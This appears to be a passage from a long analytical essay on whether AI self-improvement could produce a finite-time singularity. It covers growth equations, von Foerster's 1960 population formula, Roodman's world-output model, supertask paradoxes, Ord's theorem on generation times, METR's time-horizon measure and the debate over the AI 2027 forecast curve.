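A small error in measuring *p* can also greatly change the date of the singularity. With *A*₀ = 1 and *k* = 1 per year, the singularity comes after 1/(*p* − 1) years if *p* > 1. An estimate of 1.05 for *p*, give or take 0.05, is therefore compatible with a singularity in ten years, in a hundred years or never. The same estimate still gives a fairly precise forecast of finite growth, with a thousandfold increase between 5.0 and 6.9 years away, provided that the power law holds up to that level.

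Ord counts a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also recommends tracking how the elasticity changes and how far the generation time (the time one round of the self-improvement loop takes) can fall.

### Two types of growth explosion

In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek describe two kinds of super-exponential growth, using terms from Aghion, Jones and Jones. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound over time, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek distinguish both from a permanent increase in the growth rate, such as the rise from near zero to over 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution.

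A simple economy can produce either type of explosion. Suppose that machines do all the work, so that output is technology *A* multiplied by the stock of machines *K*, and that a fixed share *s* of output pays for new machines. If machines don't wear out, the stock grows at the rate *sA*. If technology doubles every ten years for reasons outside the model, so does this growth rate, from 5% to 10% to 20% and so on, which is a Type I explosion.

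Now suppose the machines also do the research, so that d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *K*. Dividing one equation by the other, as with Solomonoff's model, gives d*A*/d*t* = *sA*²/2 plus a constant. The *A*² term produces a singularity, so this is a Type II explosion.

A rising growth rate does not by itself mean that a quantity will reach infinity at a finite date. Ord imagines an intelligence measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. It would increase more than a thousandfold in a year, but it would still be finite at every date.

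A Type I explosion involves only a potential infinity, because each growth rate is finite and a higher one follows later. The definition of a Type II explosion is ambiguous in the same way as Hutter's definition of the singularity.

### The population equation of 1960

The population model that Thorstad recalls has already passed its date. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster's group suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can protect itself better against nature and grow faster. They made the growth rate rise with a power of the population *N*, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*,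 recounts that they fitted the curve to 24 historical estimates. The result, with *t* as the calendar year, was:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

This solves a growth equation with *p* of about 2.01 and goes to infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way.

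| Middle of the year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |
| 2026 | more than 470 billion | 8.3 billion |

The last figure in the table is a United Nations projection for 1 July 2026. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports it along with annual growth of 0.83%, whereas the formula implies growth of about 265% a year on that date. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower population estimate, 8.2 billion.

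The formula predicted the total well for about three decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993. But the growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to within a few years of the formula's publication. The real growth rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then declined, while the formula required it to keep rising. The total still looked right in the 1980s because the population had started out above the curve and took decades to fall below it. A growth equation can therefore match the level of a quantity long after it has stopped matching the growth rate.

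The formula failed because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. Technology kept improving and food supplies kept up, but greater prosperity no longer led to larger families, so the feedback broke down well before any physical limit on population stopped it. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary of United Nations figures, average births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

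Von Foerster's group did not expect an infinite population either. They joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death", and proposed keeping the population constant by reducing the birth rate. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that readers who treat the date as a serious forecast miss the original paper's tongue-in-cheek tone.

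Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes a loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The loop weakened when population growth slowed. Alexander suggests that AI could revive it by allowing money to be spent on adding AI researchers, without the need for population growth.

### Roodman's model of world output

World output has a similar history. The compact model of 2012 describes world GDP from the year 1 to 1973 with a curve proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*)², which corresponds to *p* = 1.5. A single curve gives one date but doesn't show how uncertain that date is. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, addressed this by adding randomness to the growth equation.

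Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treated the history of world output as one path of a stochastic diffusion, a process that random shocks keep pushing off course. From any starting level, such a model gives a range of possible futures and their probabilities. Roodman fitted it to estimates of output going back to 10,000 BCE or earlier. In the fitted model, output almost inevitably reaches infinity, and the median date is 2047. The model also gives even odds that output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, a finite forecast that people will be able to check.

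The model fits most of the past well. Roodman (2026) reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predicted distributions. The model fits the recent record less well, because growth in industrial countries has been fairly steady for a long time. Roodman suggests that a model with several variables might reproduce this steadiness better than one with only output.

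Roodman calls the infinity implausible but does not think this alone invalidates the approach. If the model also includes natural resources that the economy can use up, the infinities disappear, and an explosion can lead to a collapse. Roodman therefore reads the tendency to explode as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a post about the research, Roodman names AI as the most plausible route to another explosion, which could be big but would not reach infinity.

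This reading is easier to defend than the date of 2047. A model that tends to explode is evidence that feedback between output and technology can accelerate growth. The date also depends on that feedback continuing to work as it did in the past, and for population it did not.

### Singularities as signs that a model has stopped applying

Ord notes that physicists, like Solomonoff, often take a singularity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near it. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, gives the example of certain crystals whose response to an electric field rises steeply near a critical temperature. A simple formula gives an infinite response at that temperature, but measurements of several materials show a high, finite peak.

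Yakovenko applies the same idea to population. When population follows a hyperbola with *p* = 2, its inverse, 1/*N*, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. Data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, but later points bend away from it. Before 1700, growth followed a different, much slower curve, so the hyperbola describes only about three centuries of the two millennia that von Foerster's group fitted.

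On the hyperbola, the time the population needs to grow by a factor of e at its current rate equals the number of years left before the singularity. Yakovenko explains the break in the pattern by arguing that it should fail once this time becomes comparable to a human lifetime, because individual lives set the smallest time scale of the process. Turbulence is similar in that its regular pattern extends over a wide range of sizes and ends at the small scale where viscosity dominates.

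A singularity does not reveal what will replace the model. Yakovenko replaces the distance to the singularity, *T* − *t*, with √((*T* − *t*)² + *τ*²), where *τ* is 32 years. This turns the infinity into a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier applied a similar correction to the rate of growth instead of the population itself, which gives a population that levels off and never declines. Both curves approach a hyperbola in the distant past, but they imply very different futures. Yakovenko's fits the data up to 2023 better, but the United Nations projection for July 2026 is already slightly above its peak. (Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run a little lower.)

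The date of a singularity is only the latest date by which the model must fail. The model can become inaccurate earlier, as von Foerster's formula did more than thirty years before its singularity date.

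## Could infinitely many rounds of improvement be completed?

Completing infinitely many rounds of AI improvement in a finite time involves no obvious contradiction. But the rounds would have to become shorter without limit, and quickly enough that their total length stayed finite. Even then, a description of the rounds would not determine what system, if any, existed at the end.

### Zeno's runner and Thomson's lamp

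The oldest example of a supertask comes from Zeno of Elea. A runner covers half of a track, then half of the remaining distance, and so on. Zeno argued that the runner never arrives, because no one can complete infinitely many steps. But the distances 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … add up to one track, and at a steady speed the times also have a finite total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) distinguishes two meanings of completing a task, carrying out a final step and carrying out every step. The two coincide for finite tasks, but the runner carries out every step even though there is no final one.

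In the *Physics*, Aristotle answered Zeno by saying that the halves of a continuous run are only potential. A runner could make them actual by treating each midpoint as the end of one run and the start of another, but would then no longer be moving continuously, and Aristotle thought that no one could get through infinitely many actual halves. Rounds of AI improvement are more like this broken run, because each one ends with a system that then begins work on the next. Aristotle's view does not settle the matter, however, because stopping between stretches need not make the total time infinite. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum considered a runner who pauses after each stretch, with each pause shorter than the last, and the total time spent pausing can be finite, like the running time.

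Bertrand Russell suggested in the 1930s that a worker's skill might increase so fast that each task took half as long as the one before. Infinitely many tasks would then take only twice as long as the first, so Russell called this feat merely "medically" impossible. Thomson (1954), in *Tasks and Super-Tasks*, replied that Russell had not explained what it would mean to finish them all. For any number *n*, we can imagine a worker who can do *n* tasks in two minutes and then learns to do *n* + 1. But it does not follow that we can imagine a worker who has made all of these improvements.

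Thomson also tried to show that supertasks are impossible. In his example, someone presses the button of a lamp after one minute, again after another half-minute, again after a quarter, and so on, switching it on and off infinitely many times within two minutes. Thomson argued that the lamp must be either on or off at the end, but that it can be neither. It cannot be on, because each time the person turned it on they then turned it off. It cannot be off, because after the first press turned it on, they never turned it off without turning it on again.

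Benacerraf (1962) found the flaw in this argument in *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*. Suppose Aladdin and Bernard both follow Thomson's instructions, and at two minutes Aladdin's lamp is on and Bernard's is off. Neither story contradicts itself, because Thomson's reasons apply only to moments before the two minutes are up. The instructions don't specify the lamp's state at two minutes.

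John Earman and John Norton later described a mechanism that could produce either result. A metal ball bounces on a plate, lower each time, and comes to rest after infinitely many bounces in two minutes. The lamp ends up on if contact with the plate closes its circuit, and off if contact breaks it. Benacerraf did not claim to have shown that supertasks are possible, and he granted that no real lamp could complete one, since its parts would soon wear out.

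### The system at the end

Suppose AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and so on without end, and all the rounds finish before some date *T*. The system that exists at *T*, if there is one, cannot be any of the numbered systems, because each had already built a successor. No numbered system built it either, because each built only the next one in the sequence. Something other than the rounds must therefore explain its existence and abilities.

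As with the curve 1/(1 − *t*), passing every finite level before *T* does not make capability infinite at *T*. A puzzle from the mathematician John Littlewood shows how different the final value can be. Someone drops balls 1 to 10 into a huge jar and takes out ball 1, then drops in balls 11 to 20 and takes out ball 2, and so on at ever-increasing speed. After *n* steps the jar contains 9*n* balls, so the number passes every finite level. But each ball comes out at the step with its own number, so if the balls do not jump back in, the jar is empty at the end.

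A further premise can supply the missing information. If we assume, for example, that any ability an AI system acquires persists until *T*, then a system at *T* would surpass every finite level. Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, calls the break between the steps and the final state the "Benacerraf gap", and a premise that connects them a bridging principle. He discusses imaginary computers that carry out infinitely many steps in a second and then display an answer. He argues that such a machine has no output without a bridging principle, and that adding one leads to contradictions.

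*HPS 0628 Paradox*, a University of Pittsburgh course page, gives a more favorable account of supertasks, attributing such contradictions to added assumptions rather than to completing infinitely many actions. Either way, anyone who claims that AI will be infinitely capable at *T* has to separately defend the premise about persistence.

### Ord's theorem

In the continuous growth equations, AI improves at every instant. Ord points out that feedback usually comes in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the feedback howl grows louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them. People barely notice such short steps, but a round of AI improvement can last months or years.

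In Ord's model, *Aₙ* is capability after *n* rounds and *Tₙ* is the generation time of round *n*. Assume that every round produces some gain. Capability then has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … have a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- The gains from the rounds add up to more than any finite amount. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

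The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose that both conditions hold. Let *T* be the total of the generation times, and choose any level *L*. Because the gains exceed every bound, capability passes *L* at the end of some round. That round ends before *T*, since later rounds still take some time. So capability passes every finite level before *T*.
2. Suppose that the generation times have no finite total. Then only finitely many rounds end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability before that date has a finite maximum.
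3. Suppose that the gains have a finite total. Then capability has a ceiling, however many rounds there are.

The theorem implies that no gains, however large, can make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord shows this with two extreme processes, which are easier to compare if both start at *A* = 1 and have a first round of one year.

In the first process, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Capability rises from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, at about 2.1 years, it is a 620-digit number. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so only finitely many rounds are completed by any given date, and there is no singularity. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years.

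In the second process, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. After four rounds *A* is about 3.1, and after ten years it is about 11. But the lengths of the rounds now add up to a finite total, about 100.6 years, while the gains add up without limit, so the process has a singularity at that time. One second before it, *A* is only about 2,200. By year 50 each round already takes less than 10⁻²² seconds, far less time than light needs to cross an atom.

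### How quickly must rounds shorten?

Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time if each round is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is ten years. Yudkowsky's halving series also meets the Zeno condition.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the slowest speed-up that would still produce a singularity. He assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Growth was exponential if speed was proportional to knowledge, but there was a singularity if speed was proportional to the square of knowledge. This surprised him because he had expected tame behaviour in that range.

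Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he examined growth rates between the two. He started from an equation much like d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, which has no singularity. Multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithmic factor made growth faster but still produced no singularity, and he could repeat this step. At any stage, raising the last factor to a power even slightly above 1 brought the singularity back. Each further logarithm therefore brings the equation closer to having a singularity without producing one.

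Ord finds the same boundary for generation times. If the *n*th system works *n* times as fast as the first, rounds shorten as 1/*n*, and their total time grows without limit. If it works *n*² times as fast, infinitely many rounds take only about 1.6 times as long as the first round. The threshold lies just above the product *n* × log *n* × log(log *n*) × ..., which continues with ever more nested logarithms.

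One could hardly tell from records of past rounds which side of this threshold a process is on. If the first round takes one year, the hundredth takes about 88 hours when rounds shorten as 1/*n* and about 84 hours when they shorten as 1/*n*^1.01. The difference is less than 5%, but only the second process can have a singularity.

### A minimum generation time

If every round must take at least some fixed time, there can be no singularity. With a minimum of one day, for example, at most 365 rounds fit into an ordinary year, and finitely many finite gains have a finite total. The same is true in a continuous model if progress at each moment depends on capability a fixed time earlier.

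Growth can still be faster than any exponential. Suppose that every round takes 90 days and adds *A*² to *A*, starting from *A* = 1:

| Round | Capability at the end | Average doubling time during the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90 days |
| 2 | 6 | 57 days |
| 3 | 42 | 32 days |
| 4 | 1,806 | 17 days |
| 5 | about 3.3 million | 8 days |
| 6 | about 10¹³ | 4 days |

The corresponding continuous equation, d*A*/d*t* = *A*² with time measured in rounds, has a singularity after 90 days, when capability in the version with rounds has only doubled. This is because every small gain in the continuous equation contributes to further gains immediately, while a gain in the version with rounds contributes nothing until the round is over.

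The last column shows why doubling time is a misleading sign of a singularity. After the first few rounds, each 90-day round contains about twice as many doublings as the one before, so the doubling time halves every round and approaches zero even though the rounds get no shorter. A shrinking doubling time indicates super-exponential growth, but only a shrinking generation time can show that a singularity is possible. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. He concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case in models with rounds.

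### How long real rounds take

AI can improve AI through several loops of very different lengths. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Designing a better pretraining process, the main stage in which a model learns from data, takes months. Fine-tuning a trained model is another loop. Ord wants companies to report the generation times of several stages, including reinforcement learning after pretraining. The shortest loop is redesigning a scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions and tools, which takes seconds.

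The short loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may improve for a while, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A singularity would need a loop that can become arbitrarily short and still produce gains that add up without limit.

Pretraining is the most studied obstacle. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, considers what happens once AI has fully automated AI research. Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, and major releases came one to two years apart.

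The note starts from a rough estimate that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. If each new model must be trained from scratch, developers also have to halve the training time. One more doubling of efficiency lets them do this by training an equally capable model with half the computing power. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining makes a much larger difference in an aggressive scenario where one doubling would otherwise be enough, because it raises the number to two.

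Forethought also ran a simple simulation in which software efficiency initially doubles about every month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass between full automation and the singularity in the model.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
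| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining would delay progress more if automation arrived suddenly than if it arrived gradually, because training runs would still be long. The 20% estimate assumes that developers have already been shortening them as progress sped up.

Neither calculation includes a minimum generation time. The simulation treats retraining as continuous, and the simpler analysis lets training time keep halving, so both allow a singularity, which Forethought does not expect in reality. But a minimum might take effect only after enormous progress. If training time starts at 90 days and halves after every six doublings of efficiency, it is still about a day and a half after 36 doublings. Thirty of those doublings would have gone into better models, a roughly billionfold gain in efficiency. A limit on efficiency might well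 stop the process before the minimum did.

The estimate also assumes that developers can split training across enough chips to finish sooner; if they cannot, Forethought expects a much longer delay. But some improvements, such as better use of tools, need no retraining. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also concludes that workarounds could allow rapid acceleration despite long training runs and costly experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that data would also slow progress without stopping it, because systems beyond human level will have to produce better training data than people can supply.

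### The phases of a finite explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they settle at a minimum and each round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If each round adds a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential, which he considers quite plausible. An intelligence explosion would then have four phases:

1. Human researchers improve AI at an exponential rate.
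2. AI takes over more of the research and rounds become shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is again exponential but much faster.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round raises capability by 10%, that the first round takes a year, and that each later round is 10% shorter than the last. With no minimum round length, the singularity comes after ten years. If no round can take less than a week, the minimum takes effect after 38 rounds, or about 9.8 years, when capability is 37 times its starting level. At ten years, when capability would become infinite without the minimum, it is about 88 times its starting level. It continues to grow by 10% a week, or about 140-fold a year, and would pass a million times its starting level just before the end of the twelfth year, provided that the ceiling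 is higher than that.

The ceiling may be lower than the greatest intelligence possible. Ord notes that the best neural network might be far less capable than the best algorithm of another kind running on the same hardware, and that the limits of the first system in the chain might stop the process even earlier. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

Progress could also become dangerously fast without a super-exponential phase. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers alone would make in a decade.

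## What does an infinite score on a capability measure mean?

An infinite score means that a system has passed every finite value on the scale, and on some scales this takes no extraordinary ability. Suppose an AI's score is the number of questions it answers per error. An AI that answers 99% correctly scores 100, and one that makes no errors scores infinity, even if every question was easy.

Forecasters have argued about infinite scores mainly when discussing the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate.

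### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about three seconds, while making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

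success rate = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every 207 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones but grew at a similar rate.

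Kwa and colleagues point out that if an AI could do every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, its 50% horizon would have to be infinite. They add that such an AI would not be arbitrarily capable. It would only be able to do tasks that take people an arbitrarily long time. With *s*(*t*) for the success rate on tasks of length *t*, an infinite 50% horizon means:

∀*t*: *s*(*t*) ≥ 1/2. For every task length *t*, the success rate is at least one half.

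The claim covers infinitely many task lengths, but each of them is finite, like the whole numbers.

METR's formula cannot describe such a system, because it makes the success rate fall towards zero as tasks get longer. An infinite horizon requires a success rate that stops falling. To see how this could happen, set *β* to 1 and *h* to 16 hours, and suppose that the success rate falls towards a floor *q* instead of zero:

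success rate = *q* + (1 − *q*)/(1 + *t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon is then *h*/(1 − 2*q*), as long as *q* is below one half.

| Floor *q* | Success rate on 1,600-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 16 hours |
| 25% | 26% | 32 hours |
| 40% | 41% | 80 hours |
| 49% | 49.5% | 800 hours |
| 50% | 50.5% | infinite |

Between the last two rows, the success rate on 1,600-hour tasks rises by one percentage point, while the horizon goes from 800 hours to infinity. The system in the last row still fails at almost half of all long tasks, and its 80% horizon is less than 11 hours.

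### What METR can measure

To measure a horizon of a certain length, METR needs many tasks of about that length, people to complete them, and often people to grade the results. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR has since added longer tasks, but AI systems have improved faster than the tests.

Early in 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that it is so wide because the model had nearly exhausted the benchmark. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives "at least 16 hours" for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, because METR says this version of its tests cannot estimate longer horizons.

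METR updated its tests again on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published that day, also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

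A horizon also depends on which tasks and people METR uses. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same software issues. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do in moments and quickly does some that would take people extremely long. An AI could therefore have an infinite horizon on one kind of task and a short one on another.

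No set of tests could directly show that a horizon is infinite, since this would require tasks of every length. Anyone who claims that an AI has an infinite horizon needs a reason to expect its success rate to stay high on tasks longer than any it has attempted.

### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying forecast, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's methods extended METR's trend until the 80% horizon reached a threshold, which Jurkovic set at 1.5 months and Lifland at 10 years.

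The forecasters gave about 40% of the probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. It starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The next takes 4.05 months, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. The first *n* doublings take this long:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

The total stays below 45 months however large *n* is, so the curve has a singularity 45 months after the start, around the beginning of 2029. After *t* months, the horizon is 15 minutes divided by (1 − *t*/45)^6.58. This function solves the growth equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p* with *p* of about 1.15.

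The table compares this curve with exponential growth that starts at the same speed. It counts a month as 167 working hours, as METR does.

| 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.6 months | 9 months |
| 16 hours | 21 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 months | 29 months | 45 months |
| 10 years | 37 months | 73 months |
| 1,000 years | 41 months | 103 months |
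| Infinite | 45 months | never |

Both thresholds are finite, and the curve reaches the higher one eight months before its singularity. Like Chalmers's argument, the forecast requires only rapid growth over a limited range.

The table also leaves out self-improvement. The forecasters separately assumed that better AI would speed up research and applied that assumption to every curve, so even their "exponential" case grew faster than an exponential in calendar time. The 10% rule is an additional claim that longer horizons are easier to double.

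### titotal's objections

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal. The original forecast set the reduction per doubling at 10%, with no range of uncertainty and little explanation, although the date of the singularity depends heavily on it. At 5%, for example, the 45 months become 90.

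titotal also noticed that the starting horizon has no effect on this date. The date is the first doubling time divided by the reduction, or 4.5/0.1, and neither number refers to the horizon. A Reddit user tested this by starting the forecasters' simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035. On the curve itself, an AI that began at 15 nanoseconds would need about 44 months to reach 15 minutes, and would then go from 15 minutes to infinity in about one month.

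titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. The first follows the forecasters' rule, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes about 8.4% less time than the last. The second, which titotal calls "quadexp", also grows faster than any exponential but has no singularity. The curves fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months. Kwa and colleagues had kept to a simple exponential for a similar reason. With only 12 leading models to fit, they thought a curve with more adjustable numbers was more likely to overfit than to predict well.

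The forecasters gave several reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth, and titotal disputed each one. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal replied that this makes progress look faster than it is, because METR dates models by their release. Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Another reason was that superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon. The forecasters themselves expressed doubt about this, because METR grades AI systems on their absolute success rate, and even people succeed less often as tasks get longer.

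titotal also rejected the idea of an infinite horizon, on the ground that it would literally describe a task that a person could finish only in an infinite amount of time. This misreads the measure. An infinite horizon requires success on finite tasks of every length, not on an infinitely long task. But titotal is right that horizons of this size are far removed from any evidence. A horizon of a thousand years refers to work that would take one person a thousand years, and METR can only time people on tasks they can finish.

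### The forecasters' reply

In late 2025 the forecasters published a long reply. They accepted some of the corrections and paid titotal $500 for finding errors, but continued to defend faster-than-exponential growth.

The forecasters define a task's length by how long people take to do it, as METR does. To have an infinite horizon in this sense, an AI must succeed often enough at every task that people can do. The forecasters also require it to work as quickly as a typical human engineer and to use no more than a proportionate share of computing power. They distinguish this definition from the view, held by some people, that length means intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps a task involves. An infinite horizon seems absurd on that view, because some tasks will always be too hard for any AI.

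They considered whether a superintelligent AI, far better than today's human coders at planning and carrying out long tasks, would meet this 80% standard at every task length. Its success rate might rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or eventually drop below 80%. They thought the first two much more likely. For example, they imagined human coders running 100 times faster. If a normal coder has at least a 1.6% chance of completing a task, someone with time for 100 independent attempts has at least an 80% chance of completing it at least once.

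This illustration depends on the coders recognising which attempt succeeded, which is often difficult when a task requires judgment. It also requires the 1.6% to hold at every task length. If people's success rate approaches zero as tasks get longer, the faster coders' horizon would be very long but finite, because with any fixed speed-up, even a millionfold one, they would succeed less than 80% of the time beyond some length.

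The forecasters also argued that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task. They think going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends more on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. These skills apply to almost any long task, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once.

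They answered the objection about 15 nanoseconds by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. They assume that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, not on the date. If each doubling from 15 minutes upwards takes 10% less time than the one before, then doublings below 15 minutes should take longer than 4.5 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and the singularity would come after about 163 years instead of 45 months.

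This reply answers the objection. In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, lowering *A*₀ while keeping *k* fixed delays the singularity. The Reddit user's test kept the first doubling time fixed, which amounts to raising *k* by a large factor. The reply shows that the rule is less strange than it looked, but not that it is true.

The forecasters also corrected a programming error that had produced implausible estimates of AI's past effect on research speed, which alone made their median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Together with other changes, the corrections moved Lifland's median under this method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

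In a separate error, the forecasters' published graph did not follow their stated rule. Its curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. In August of that year, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which a commenter responding to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called strong evidence against the curve. But the stated rule gives 30 minutes by the middle of August, before any speed-up from AI research. Plain exponential growth gives the same figure, so GPT-5's result could not distinguish the rule from exponential growth.

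Their next forecast, the AI Futures Model, kept the rule that each doubling is easier than the last, but changed the median estimate of the reduction from 10% to 8%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, this would move the singularity from 45 months to 56. They measured progress in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it), as the original model had done under another name. They also dropped a part of the old forecast that used a separate benchmark, and added diminishing returns to software research. In February 2026 a METR researcher published a simplified version, which forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research and development, also a finite milestone.

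### Singularities that depend on the measure

Ord compares two measures of a system's reliability: the mean time between failures and the percentage of tasks it gets right. If the percentage reaches 100% on some date, the mean time between failures goes to infinity on that date. The infinite score means only that the system has stopped making mistakes, which is possible.

The same thing happens with the number of questions per error. Suppose an AI's accuracy starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month. It answers 10 questions per error at the start, 20 after 5 months, 40 after 7½ months and 80 after 8¾ months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's speed explosion. The score becomes infinite after ten months, even though accuracy has risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

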